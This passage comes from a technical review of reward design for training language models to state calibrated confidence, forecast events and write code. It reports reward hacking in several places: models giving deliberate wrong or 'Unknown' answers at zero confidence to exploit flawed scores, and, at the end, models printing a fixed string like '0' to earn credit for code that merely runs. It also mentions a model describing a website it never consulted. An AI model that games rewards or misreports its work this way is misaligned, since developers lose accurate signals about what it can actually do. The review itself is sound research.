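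Shuffling the confidence figures among the questions keeps their overall spread but breaks their link to particular answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, this check raised ECE on unfamiliar tests only from 0.16 to 0.19, compared with 0.50 after correctness-only training, so about nine-tenths of the improvement remained. Most of the gain therefore came from a change in the spread of the numbers, though Lee and Lee correctly present the result as evidence that not all of it did. The AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance, is consistent with this.

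RLCR's AUROC of 0.68 on unfamiliar tests in the original experiment is much better evidence of self-knowledge. Lee and Lee repeated the HotpotQA training and got 0.57, though on a different mix of tests.

### Rewards that pay for deliberate errors

The theory predicts that some confidence rewards will lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues tested this with 13 rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets. They also trained two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B, on some of those datasets. The table shows Qwen2.5's accuracy on a selection of questions, grouped by difficulty. HotpotQA-Modified is HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

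| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath-103K, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Minus Brier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 31.9% | 0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 27.5% | 0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% |

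The HotpotQA-Modified results fit the theory well. The doubled Brier penalty, which makes giving up the better choice when the chance of being right is below 50%, cut accuracy by more than half on the hard questions and by about a sixth on the easy ones. The full-strength log score, with its threshold of about 65%, lowered accuracy further on both. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

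BigMath fits this explanation less well, because the model got only about a third of the hard problems right, yet the doubled penalty did almost no harm there. This may be because the model would have had to recognize the hard problems to give up only on those, while giving up on everything would have lost it a lot of reward on the easy ones. On DeepMath-103K, the model did give up on everything, which was a good policy under that reward because its accuracy was close to or below 50% at every level of difficulty.

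Two experiments by Damani and colleagues also show that a faulty reward does not always make a model give up. In a toy task, a model had to predict the next draw from a distribution over five options after seeing at most five earlier draws, and it could decline by answering −1. When the reward was correctness plus the log score, the model declined nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero. When the Brier score replaced the log score, it got 34% right, with an ECE of 0.02. But a model they trained on HotpotQA with the same log-score reward reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of giving up. Tan and colleagues did see a collapse on similar data with a smaller model, so a designer can't rely on a model failing to exploit the flaw in the reward.

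The collapse is much more reliable when the reward gives no points for correctness. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained on correctness and trained it further with the Brier penalty alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence, resulting in zero accuracy and a perfect Brier score.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) also trains for calibration alone, using a log score with limits at the extremes. Damani and colleagues say it avoids the collapse by applying the reward only to the part of the response that deals with confidence, not to the answer. They tried a version of this on their correctness-trained model, replacing the log score with the Brier penalty. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, so the model had mostly learned its average accuracy rather than which answers to doubt.

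Tan and colleagues also tested whether rewards that penalize underconfidence more heavily than overconfidence produce more confident models, and whether the opposite weighting produces less confident ones. They subtracted average confidence from accuracy for each trained model. The results mostly followed the predicted order, with correctness alone producing the most overconfident models and the Brier-log hybrid the least. Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K was the exception, which they attributed to a high rate of badly formatted answers.

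### The cost in accuracy

Damani and colleagues say, in line with their proof, that the calibration term does not reduce accuracy. Their HotpotQA results are compatible with this, since the difference in accuracy was 0.9 points and each figure has a margin of error of about three points. Detecting a small loss would take several such comparisons together.

| Experiment | Correctness only | RLCR | Difference |
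|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | −0.9 |
| Lee and Lee: Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | −0.6 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | −1.6 |
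| Ma and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% | 56.5% | −0.9 |

RLCR was less accurate on the trained task in all nine. Most of the losses are too small to matter individually, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce nine differences in the same direction. On unfamiliar tests, however, RLCR beat correctness alone in three of Lee and Lee's four runs, by two to four points.

Ma and colleagues offer an explanation for the loss of accuracy. If a model is overconfident on average, an update aimed only at calibration has to lower its average confidence, and it can do so by making confident responses rarer. If the more confident responses are also more often right, making them rarer works against accuracy. Ma and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the direction that improves calibration fastest points partly away from the one that improves accuracy fastest.

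This result doesn't contradict the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which describes where training should end up, not how it gets there. The result also doesn't quite apply to RLCR, because its proof concerns a penalty on the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, whereas RLCR scores each response separately. If every response to a question states 90% confidence, the Brier penalty is 0.01 for the right ones and 0.81 for the wrong ones, so it pushes an overconfident model toward right answers.

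The correctness reward and the Brier penalty conflict when the stated confidence is below 50%, because the penalty is then larger for right answers than for wrong ones. At confidence c, being right instead of wrong is worth 2c points under RLCR and 1 point under correctness alone. The RLCR difference is 1.6 points at 80% confidence but only 0.4 at 20%. We therefore expect models trained with RLCR to learn less from hard questions and perhaps more from easy ones. GRPO would cancel some of this difference where researchers keep its division by the spread of scores.

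In Ma and colleagues' experiment, RLCR was two to three points more accurate than correctness-only training on MATH-500 and the 2023 AMC, an American school competition, and slightly more accurate on the 2024 AMC. It was less accurate on the two hardest sets, from the invitational round of the same competition, scoring 32.8% against 40.0% on the 2024 problems and 24.1% against 28.3% on the 2025 problems. Each of those sets has only 30 problems, so the larger gap amounts to about two problems.

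Stronger support comes from Tan and colleagues' results on DeepMath-103K. The second column below follows from their reward formulas.

| Reward | Value of being right instead of wrong, at 40% confidence | Accuracy: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 53% / 39% / 42% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.80 | 51% / 38% / 40% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.65 | 49% / 36% / 39% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.51 | 33% / 23% / 29% |

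In theory, none of the four rewards encourages a model to answer wrongly on purpose, but accuracy still falls as the reward for being right at low confidence shrinks. The hybrid also penalizes confident errors without limit, which alone might have disrupted training.

Ma and colleagues propose DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), which trains the answer and the stated confidence separately. The words of the reasoning and answer get an advantage based only on correctness. The words of the confidence statement get an advantage based on how close the stated number is to a target. The target combines whether that response was correct with the share of correct responses in its group of eight, which is less noisy than a single result.

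DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy on the five mathematics sets, with an ECE of 0.13. RLCR averaged 56.5% with an ECE of 0.14, so DCPO's advantage is in accuracy. Correctness-only training reached 60.4%, but only 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO and kept the rest, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.26. This is the most direct evidence that the separation matters, although it comes from one model and some of the test sets are very small.

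DCPO also has a design flaw, because it penalizes the plain distance between the stated confidence and the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose six of eight responses are right, the mixture is half and half, and the model can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones. The target is then 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one. The model minimizes the average distance by stating 87.5%, although its actual accuracy is 75%. The good ECE suggests this did little damage in practice.

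RL-ARC limits the loss of accuracy while keeping a single reward instead of separating the signals. In the three mathematics runs, it was 0.3, 0.5 and 2.8 points less accurate than correctness-only training, compared with 2.0, 0.6 and 7.4 points for RLCR.

### A stated threshold or a stated confidence

Wu and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 17,000 mathematics problems, at first with an open rubric, in which each question came with a randomly chosen threshold and the matching penalty for errors. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty. This may be partly because they used GRPO for this run, which cancels out the size of the penalty in groups without a correct answer.

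They then had the model write a confidence instead and scored it with the Brier-type reward. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, the older algorithm with a second network, for both this run and its correctness-only comparison. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of ECE.

| Test | Accuracy: correctness only / Brier-type | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.5% / 75.5% | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.88 / 0.96 |
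| AIME 2025 | 60.8% / 62.1% | 0.30 / 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.95 |
| BeyondAIME | 36.1% / 39.5% | 0.56 / 0.18 | 0.79 / 0.90 |

BeyondAIME is a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in AIME. The small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones on this set far better than GPT-5, which had an AUROC of 0.71. However, GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems and had no special training for this test.

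The second network in the correctness-only run learns to predict the reward, so its output estimates the chance that the answer is right. On BeyondAIME its calibration error was 0.06, lower than that of any confidence the models stated. All-or-nothing training can therefore produce good confidence estimates as a by-product, although they never appear in the response.

Neither source of confidence transferred fully to SimpleQA. The model's calibration error there fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, after training only on mathematics. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration as comparable to that of much larger models. But the model was right only 6% of the time, and their figures for a 50% threshold imply that at least 40% of its responses were wrong answers with a stated confidence of 50% or more. The second network's estimates had a calibration error of 0.67.

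### Does the number change the wording?

The rewards above depend only on whether the answer is right and what confidence number accompanies it, so they don't directly encourage a model to write "possibly" or "I think" in the sentences people mostly read. In an example from Damani and colleagues, models were asked who won an oceanography award in 2018. The correctness-only model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence, and the RLCR model gave a different wrong name with 25% confidence. Both answer fields contained an unqualified name, so a reader who saw only the answer would have had no warning from either.

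Doubt did appear in the RLCR model's separate analysis, which mentioned that the person it had named wasn't well known in the field, but the analysis also described the contents of a website the model hadn't consulted. Such text still carries some information about whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues deleted the confidence figures from RLCR's responses and trained classifiers to predict correctness from what remained. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with these responses than with the correctness-only model's. At 7 billion parameters there was little difference, presumably because a larger classifier could find the weak points in the solution itself. The prompt had asked for the analysis, however, so this isn't evidence that the model would express doubt unprompted. On mathematics the analyses were mostly generic.

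Wu and colleagues came closer to ordinary writing by having the model attach a confidence and a short explanation to every step of its solution. Only the final answer had a known result, so they combined the step confidences into one number and scored that. Multiplying them let the model be overconfident in each step, because ten steps at 80% give an overall confidence of 11%, a reasonable figure for a wrong answer. Using the lowest confidence instead made the model identify its weakest step. With GPT-5 judging each step, the AUROC was 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with multiplication and 0.79 after training with the minimum. The model therefore learned to express confidence in individual statements, but through numbers in tags rather than its wording.

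Learning to express uncertainty in one way, such as abstaining, may not carry over to another, such as stating confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. At test time they told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.37 of the model trained on correctness alone.

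## Training experiments on forecasting: learning probabilities from events that happen or do not

A forecasting model states the probability of an event, such as a ceasefire before March, rather than the probability that its own answer is right. The same scoring rules apply, but even a perfect forecaster can't be certain of the outcome, and each question resolves only once. In this section, partial credit means credit for a well-judged probability.

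### Learning from a single outcome

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) uses a die to illustrate the difficulty of learning probabilities from single outcomes. The best forecast that a fair die will show a six is 1 in 6, or about 17%, but no roll gives that forecast the highest score. A forecast of 0% scores better when the die shows any of the other five numbers, and a forecast of 100% scores better when it shows a six.

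The table gives the average reward for four forecasts of an event that has a 70% chance of happening. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the forecast is on the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise.

| Forecast | Right side of 50% | Brier (negative) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.70 | −0.246 | −0.685 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.210 | −0.611 |
| 90% | 0.70 | −0.250 | −0.765 |
| 99% | 0.70 | −0.294 | −1.389 |

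When an event has a 70% chance of happening, the all-or-nothing reward is the same on average for forecasts of 51%, 70% and 99%. The Brier and log scores both favor 70%, but they favor it over higher forecasts only because those occasionally lose by a lot. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 90% beats one of 70% by 0.08 when the event happens and loses to it by 0.32 when it doesn't. The honest forecast of 70% therefore does worse on 70% of such questions but scores 0.04 better on average. If an algorithm responded only to which forecast scored higher, not by how much, it would train the model to exaggerate its confidence.

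A model forecasting a yes-or-no event can't choose whether the event happens, so it can't improve its score by making a deliberate error. Developers can therefore safely use the Brier or log score without adding points for correctness.

### Standard GRPO and extreme forecasts

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tests whether four training algorithms produce calibrated probabilities under the same log-score reward. The algorithms are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), standard GRPO, GRPO without its division by the standard deviation, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each response's score with the mean score of the other responses to the same prompt.

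In the first task, the researchers knew the true probabilities. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, drew a rate for each category at random between 0 and 1, and used that rate as the probability that each question's answer was yes. The "language model" was a minimal one that took the category as input and picked a probability from 1% to 99%.

In the second task, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real biological experiments. Each question asked how likely it was that suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The effect was strong in half the examples, and the test used genes that the model hadn't seen suppressed in training. Accuracy below is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%.

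| Algorithm | Synthetic task: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Gene task: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the synthetic task, the model trained with standard GRPO forecast 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below it. This explains the size of the error, since rates spread evenly between 50% and 100% average 75%, which makes a forecast of 99% too high by 24 points on average. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem on either task.

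The gene result probably overstates how badly a careful developer would do with standard GRPO. For the other three algorithms, Bereket and Leskovec used the version of the model that scored best on validation questions. The GRPO model's validation score started falling early, but they still took the model from the same late point in training because they wanted to see where it would end up. The synthetic result depends less on this choice, and it held when they varied the number of updates per batch and the strength of clipping.

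### Why dividing by the spread causes overconfidence

All the forecasts in a group are for the same event, so they are scored against the same outcome. Suppose a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 90%, for an event with a true chance of 70%. As in any group of two, GRPO gives the higher-scoring forecast an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however far apart their scores are.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
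|---|---|---|---|
| Log-score lead of 90% over 70% | 0.25 | −1.10 | −0.15 |
| GRPO advantage of the 90% forecast | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

GRPO favors the exaggerated forecast even though the log score favors the honest one. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards removes the extra penalty for a confident miss, so all that matters is which forecast scored higher.

In larger groups, the effect depends on how much the scores vary under each outcome. Let σ₁ be the typical standard deviation of a group's scores when the event happens and σ₀ the standard deviation when it doesn't. Bereket and Leskovec show that GRPO in effect replaces the true chance p with

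distorted target = (p ÷ σ₁) ÷ (p ÷ σ₁ + (1 − p) ÷ σ₀)

If the standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁ are equal, the target is still p. But once a model's forecasts cluster above 50%, its scores vary more when the event doesn't happen, so σ₀ is larger than σ₁ and GRPO gives too little weight to events that don't happen.

When forecasts cluster closely around some value q, the first condition in Tan and colleagues' theorem makes σ₁ ÷ σ₀ equal to (1 − q) ÷ q under any smooth proper scoring rule. The distorted odds are then the true odds multiplied by the odds the model currently states. If an event has a true chance of 70% and the model correctly forecasts 70%, its target is 84%. When its forecasts reach 84%, the target rises to 93%, and then to 97%. For an event with a true chance of 30%, the target falls to 16%, then 7%, then 3%. Switching from the log score to the Brier score therefore doesn't solve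 the problem, but leaving out the division does.

### Contests that pay only the winner

Human forecasters face a similar incentive in contests with a single prize. In 2007, Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed that forecasters who care about beating their rivals should report more extreme probabilities than they believe, even when a proper scoring rule decides the ranking. Suppose ten people all think an event has a 70% chance, and nine of them say so. If the tenth says 75%, that person has a 70% chance of winning outright. An honest answer would have guaranteed only a ten-way tie.

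In 2018, Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed as a remedy a contest that awards one point per question by lottery, with better scores giving a better chance of winning the point. The forecaster with the most points wins the prize. Under their assumptions, honest forecasting is the best strategy, because the chance of winning each point depends on the size of the score and not just on its rank. Under standard GRPO, a group of two forecasts is a winner-take-all contest between samples from the same model.

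### The same distortion on real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found the problem on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract's price serves as the crowd's forecast. They trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 10,000 resolved questions. The model was given news headlines from before each forecast date, and its reward was the negative Brier score. It saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, because repeating them would have let it memorize the outcomes.

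After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Some events are near-certain, so an extreme forecast isn't necessarily a bad one. But in one response the model wrote "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", when a good forecaster would have gone below 1 to allow for having missed something.

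Removing the division sometimes made the model produce gibberish or switch between English and Chinese in the middle of a sentence. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for these faults, and for leaving out an explanation, before training on another 100,000 questions generated from sources such as news articles. The table shows results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, where always forecasting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

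| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is another algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing by the spread. It outperformed o1 by a statistically significant margin, but it had the benefit of combining seven forecasts. GRPO without division led o1 by nearly as much, though the difference was not quite significant. The market far outperformed every model. Still, the models' forecasts contained some information that market prices lacked, since simulated one-share bets on every question returned over 10% for both trained models. Almost all of ReMax's profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%.

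### More than two outcomes

Many questions have several possible outcomes, such as which of eight candidates will win. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to these. For each outcome k, GRPO replaces the true probability q(k) with a target proportional to

q(k) ÷ (σ(k) + ε)

where σ(k) is the standard deviation of the model's scores when outcome k occurs and ε is the tiny constant in GRPO's denominator.

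With several outcomes, the distortion can make the target too confident or too cautious. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If their standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the target becomes 77%, 19% and 4%, which is too confident. If they are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it becomes 44%, 33% and 22%, which is too cautious. Other patterns can shift probability from one outcome to another. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is at least as concentrated as the true distribution when more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations.

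They then trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, with and without the division, under both the Brier and log rewards. The Brier score here adds the squared errors for all outcomes and runs from 0 to 2.

| Reward | Division by the spread | Brier score | Log score | Invalid forecasts, out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
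| Log | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Division made both scores worse under both rewards. Accuracy didn't differ significantly among the forecasts that were valid in both runs of a pair. The log-reward pair is the cleaner comparison, because roughly half the gap in Brier score in the Brier pair comes from invalid forecasts, which receive the worst possible score. The model trained with the log reward and division did worse than the untrained model, which scored 0.731. The distortion made forecasts too confident in all these runs. It could in theory flatten forecasts instead, but that didn't happen in these experiments.

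Ye and colleagues' full system, AlphaBet, leaves out the division. The model searches a dated archive of news, reads articles, runs calculations and gives a probability for each outcome of an event. It repeats this on several dates before the event resolves, and each forecast gets its own Brier reward.

| Model | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | Brier score | FutureX: accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
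| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

Finding better articles explains only a small part of the improvement. When Ye and colleagues gave various models the articles AlphaBet had found instead of the untrained model's, Brier scores improved by 0.011 to 0.016. When they kept the articles the same and replaced the untrained model with AlphaBet, the score improved by about 0.06. More than half of that advantage remained when neither model had any articles, which means much of the improvement came from learning to turn a question into sensible probabilities.

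### Outcomes or market prices as the target

Training a model to match a market price avoids the noise of single outcomes. Levy compared the two kinds of target in a simulation, using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from the true answers. For another copy, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance, flipped a coin weighted to match, and used the result, 0 or 100, as the target. The second copy did nearly as well as the first in one run, but in another run, with different coin flips, it ended up closer to a model that had learned only the answer format.

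Levy then trained the small model on the prices of 512 Polymarket questions, and it came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to imitate a market, but not that it forecasts better than Sonnet, because Levy measured agreement with prices rather than with outcomes.

The simulation may also make outcomes look like worse training targets than they are. Levy describes GRPO with the usual division, which distorts learning from random outcomes but not from prices. When the target is a price of 63%, a forecast of 63% scores best in every group, however the algorithm rescales the scores. The models trained on outcomes without the division did well, at least when they had thousands of questions so that luck could average out.

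Another way to reduce noise is to have a second model grade the forecaster's work against a rubric, as in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026). This removes luck from the score but makes it depend on how the second model judges good forecasting.

### Accuracy, Brier and log rewards compared

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of an accuracy-only reward on real events in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to give a name and its confidence in that name. Because the model chose its own answer, it could again give a wrong one on purpose.

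The researchers compared three rewards: correctness alone, correctness minus the Brier penalty (which they call the Brier score), and the second reward plus another point for a correct answer. On 207 validation questions, training on correctness alone produced such poor confidence figures that the model would have scored higher by stating 0% every time. The second reward fixed the calibration and improved accuracy. The third matched it on calibration and had the best accuracy of the three.

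The difference came from hard questions. With correctness minus Brier, the model answered "Unknown" at almost zero confidence in about 40% of its responses, compared with about 4% when a correct answer earned the extra point. In theory, an honest guess always scores better on average than "Unknown" under both rewards, but the margin can be so small that a little overconfidence makes the guess score worse. The table shows the average reward for a guess with a 10% chance of being right.

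| Reward | Guess at 10% confidence | Guess at 30% confidence | "Unknown" at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0 |
| With the extra point | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0 |

Under correctness minus Brier, a guess scores less on average than "Unknown" whenever the stated confidence is more than double the true chance of being right. An overconfident model can therefore learn to answer "Unknown" to hard questions before it learns to state low confidence. Whether this is a fault depends on the use. Someone looking for unlikely possibilities would want the guesses, but someone who reads only the answer and ignores the stated confidence might be better off with "Unknown".

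*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five proper scoring rules on yes-or-no questions. The researchers trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, without dividing by the spread, and tested it on 965 others. The last row of the table shows what a model would have scored by always forecasting 27%, the share of training questions that resolved yes.

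| Reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Before training | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Always 27% | 0.204 | −0.598 | 0.015 | 0.5 |

The log and Brier rewards produced almost equally good forecasters. Each main result comes from a single training run, and when the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall scores depended on the seed. Across seeds, though, the Brier-trained models still gained more from using information about the event, while the log-trained models gained more from reducing random variation between forecasts.

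Beta(8,8) is the most interesting of the five rewards for comparing all-or-nothing rewards with graded ones. Like the other beta scores, it averages penalties over many thresholds, but it puts most of the weight on thresholds near 50%. If all the weight were at 50%, it would become an all-or-nothing reward for being on the right side of 50%. The model trained with Beta(8,8) had the worst calibration of the five, only slightly better than the untrained model's, as we would expect from a reward that barely distinguishes 80% from 95%. This result is tentative because it comes from one run, with settings that the researchers didn't tune for each reward.

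Training stability may be a more practical basis for choosing between the Brier and log scores. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic reports that training GPT-OSS-120B was more stable with the Brier score, and suggests that the score's limited range is the reason. Turtel and colleagues limited the log score by treating any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, which may be why their log-score run went smoothly.

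### Retreating to the base rate

A model can get a respectable score without knowing anything about individual events if it always forecasts the base rate, which is how often such events happen. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage this. That would be a problem if the model ignored evidence it could have used. For a model with no other information, the base rate is the honest forecast, and any proper scoring rule should favor it.

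ECE can't detect whether a model has simply learned to forecast the base rate for every question. In the comparison of five rewards, always forecasting 27% would have had a lower ECE than any trained model. AUROC is more useful here because it is 0.5 for any constant forecast. All five trained models had a higher AUROC than the untrained one, so they hadn't just learned the base rate, although the gains were only 0.01 to 0.03. Their forecasts did shift toward low probabilities, as they should have when only 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, so much of the improvement may have come from correcting a general tendency to forecast yes too often.

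Mantic's results include a similar check. Mantic rescales the log score so that always forecasting 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. Training raised GPT-OSS-120B from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models Mantic tested. Always forecasting 18.8%, the share of equivalent questions in the previous tournament that resolved yes, would have scored 22.3. That is nearly half of the trained model's score, but the model was already well above it before training, and training widened the gap.

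## Training experiments on code and other tasks with checkable parts

Unlike a yes-or-no forecast, which has a single outcome, a program can pass some of its tests and fail others. Developers can reward a model only when its program passes every test, or based on the share of tests it passes. They have a similar choice with multi-step questions, because a checker can look for the intermediate facts as well as the final answer. In this section, partial credit means credit for parts of an answer.

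### All tests or the share of tests passed

Li and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of the two rewards for code, changing only the reward within each pair of runs. They trained three open models on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 newer ones. Every run had 768 updates, with 64 problems per update, 16 programs per problem and no KL penalty. They used GRPO for all three models and repeated one comparison with RLOO, which leaves out GRPO's division by the spread of scores.

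The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. With 16 tries, a problem counts as solved if at least one of 16 programs passes every test.

| Model and algorithm | One try: all-or-nothing | One try: share of tests | 16 tries: all-or-nothing | 16 tries: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
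| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Under GRPO, the DeepSeek model improved faster at first with partial credit, but the all-or-nothing run caught up. The two rewards led to similar final scores on a single try for every model except Qwen3-4B, which did better with the all-or-nothing reward.

With 16 tries per problem, the all-or-nothing model did better in all four pairs, by about two points, or roughly eight problems. In the first pair, the all-or-nothing model alone solved 15 test problems, and the partial-credit model alone solved eight. If the rewards were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The agreement among all four pairs is stronger evidence, although they share the same test problems. The experiment shows fairly clearly that rewarding the share of tests passed didn't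 help, and less clearly that it hurt.

Li and colleagues also tried two variants of the partial-credit reward, and neither changed the overall result. One gave more weight to harder tests, judging difficulty by how often programs from three models passed them. With this reward, the DeepSeek model trained using GRPO scored 40.4% with one try and 55.3% with 16. The other variant rewarded the share of tests passed for the first 256 updates, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. It scored 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout. The training settings were the same for every reward, which makes the comparison fair but could disadvantage a reward that needs different settings.

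### Why a higher pass rate can mislead

The share-of-tests reward gave the model more to learn from. Among groups whose scores differed, 78% contained at least three different pass rates. Li and colleagues therefore examined whether the resulting updates moved the model toward correct programs.

The researchers took 392 problems for which a model early in training had written 16 programs each, none fully successful. They made one small update based on the pass rates and measured whether it raised the probability of a correct program by DeepSeek-R1. The probability barely changed. When they added a reworded version of the correct program to the group, the probability rose more clearly under either reward.

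They then made a separate update for each failed program. Within many groups, some of these updates made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely, so they largely cancelled out. One task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One program, which relied on dividing enormous whole numbers, passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, so training favored it. Another was closer to the right method but failed every test because of a logical error, so training discouraged it.

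To see how common this was, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. On 57% of the problems, training favored a program with an unhelpful approach and discouraged one that was close to correct. That figure fell to 21.5% when they used a different model as the judge and gave it stricter instructions. A related result varied less with the judge and instructions. On 29% to 37% of the problems with both kinds of failure, the best program with an unhelpful approach passed more tests than the best nearly correct one.

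The update test tracked only one correct program per problem, so it could have missed progress toward a different solution. Its results also explain why partial credit might fail to help, but not why it might do worse than a reward that provides no training signal from the same groups.

### Paying for programs that merely run

The clearest case of gaming is in *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-4B to solve competition problems in Lua, a programming language with much less public code than Python. The usual reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Two extra runs also gave 0.2 to a program that ran without an error but produced the wrong output.

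The models learned to collect the 0.2 faster than they learned to solve problems. In the responses the researchers inspected, the models often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

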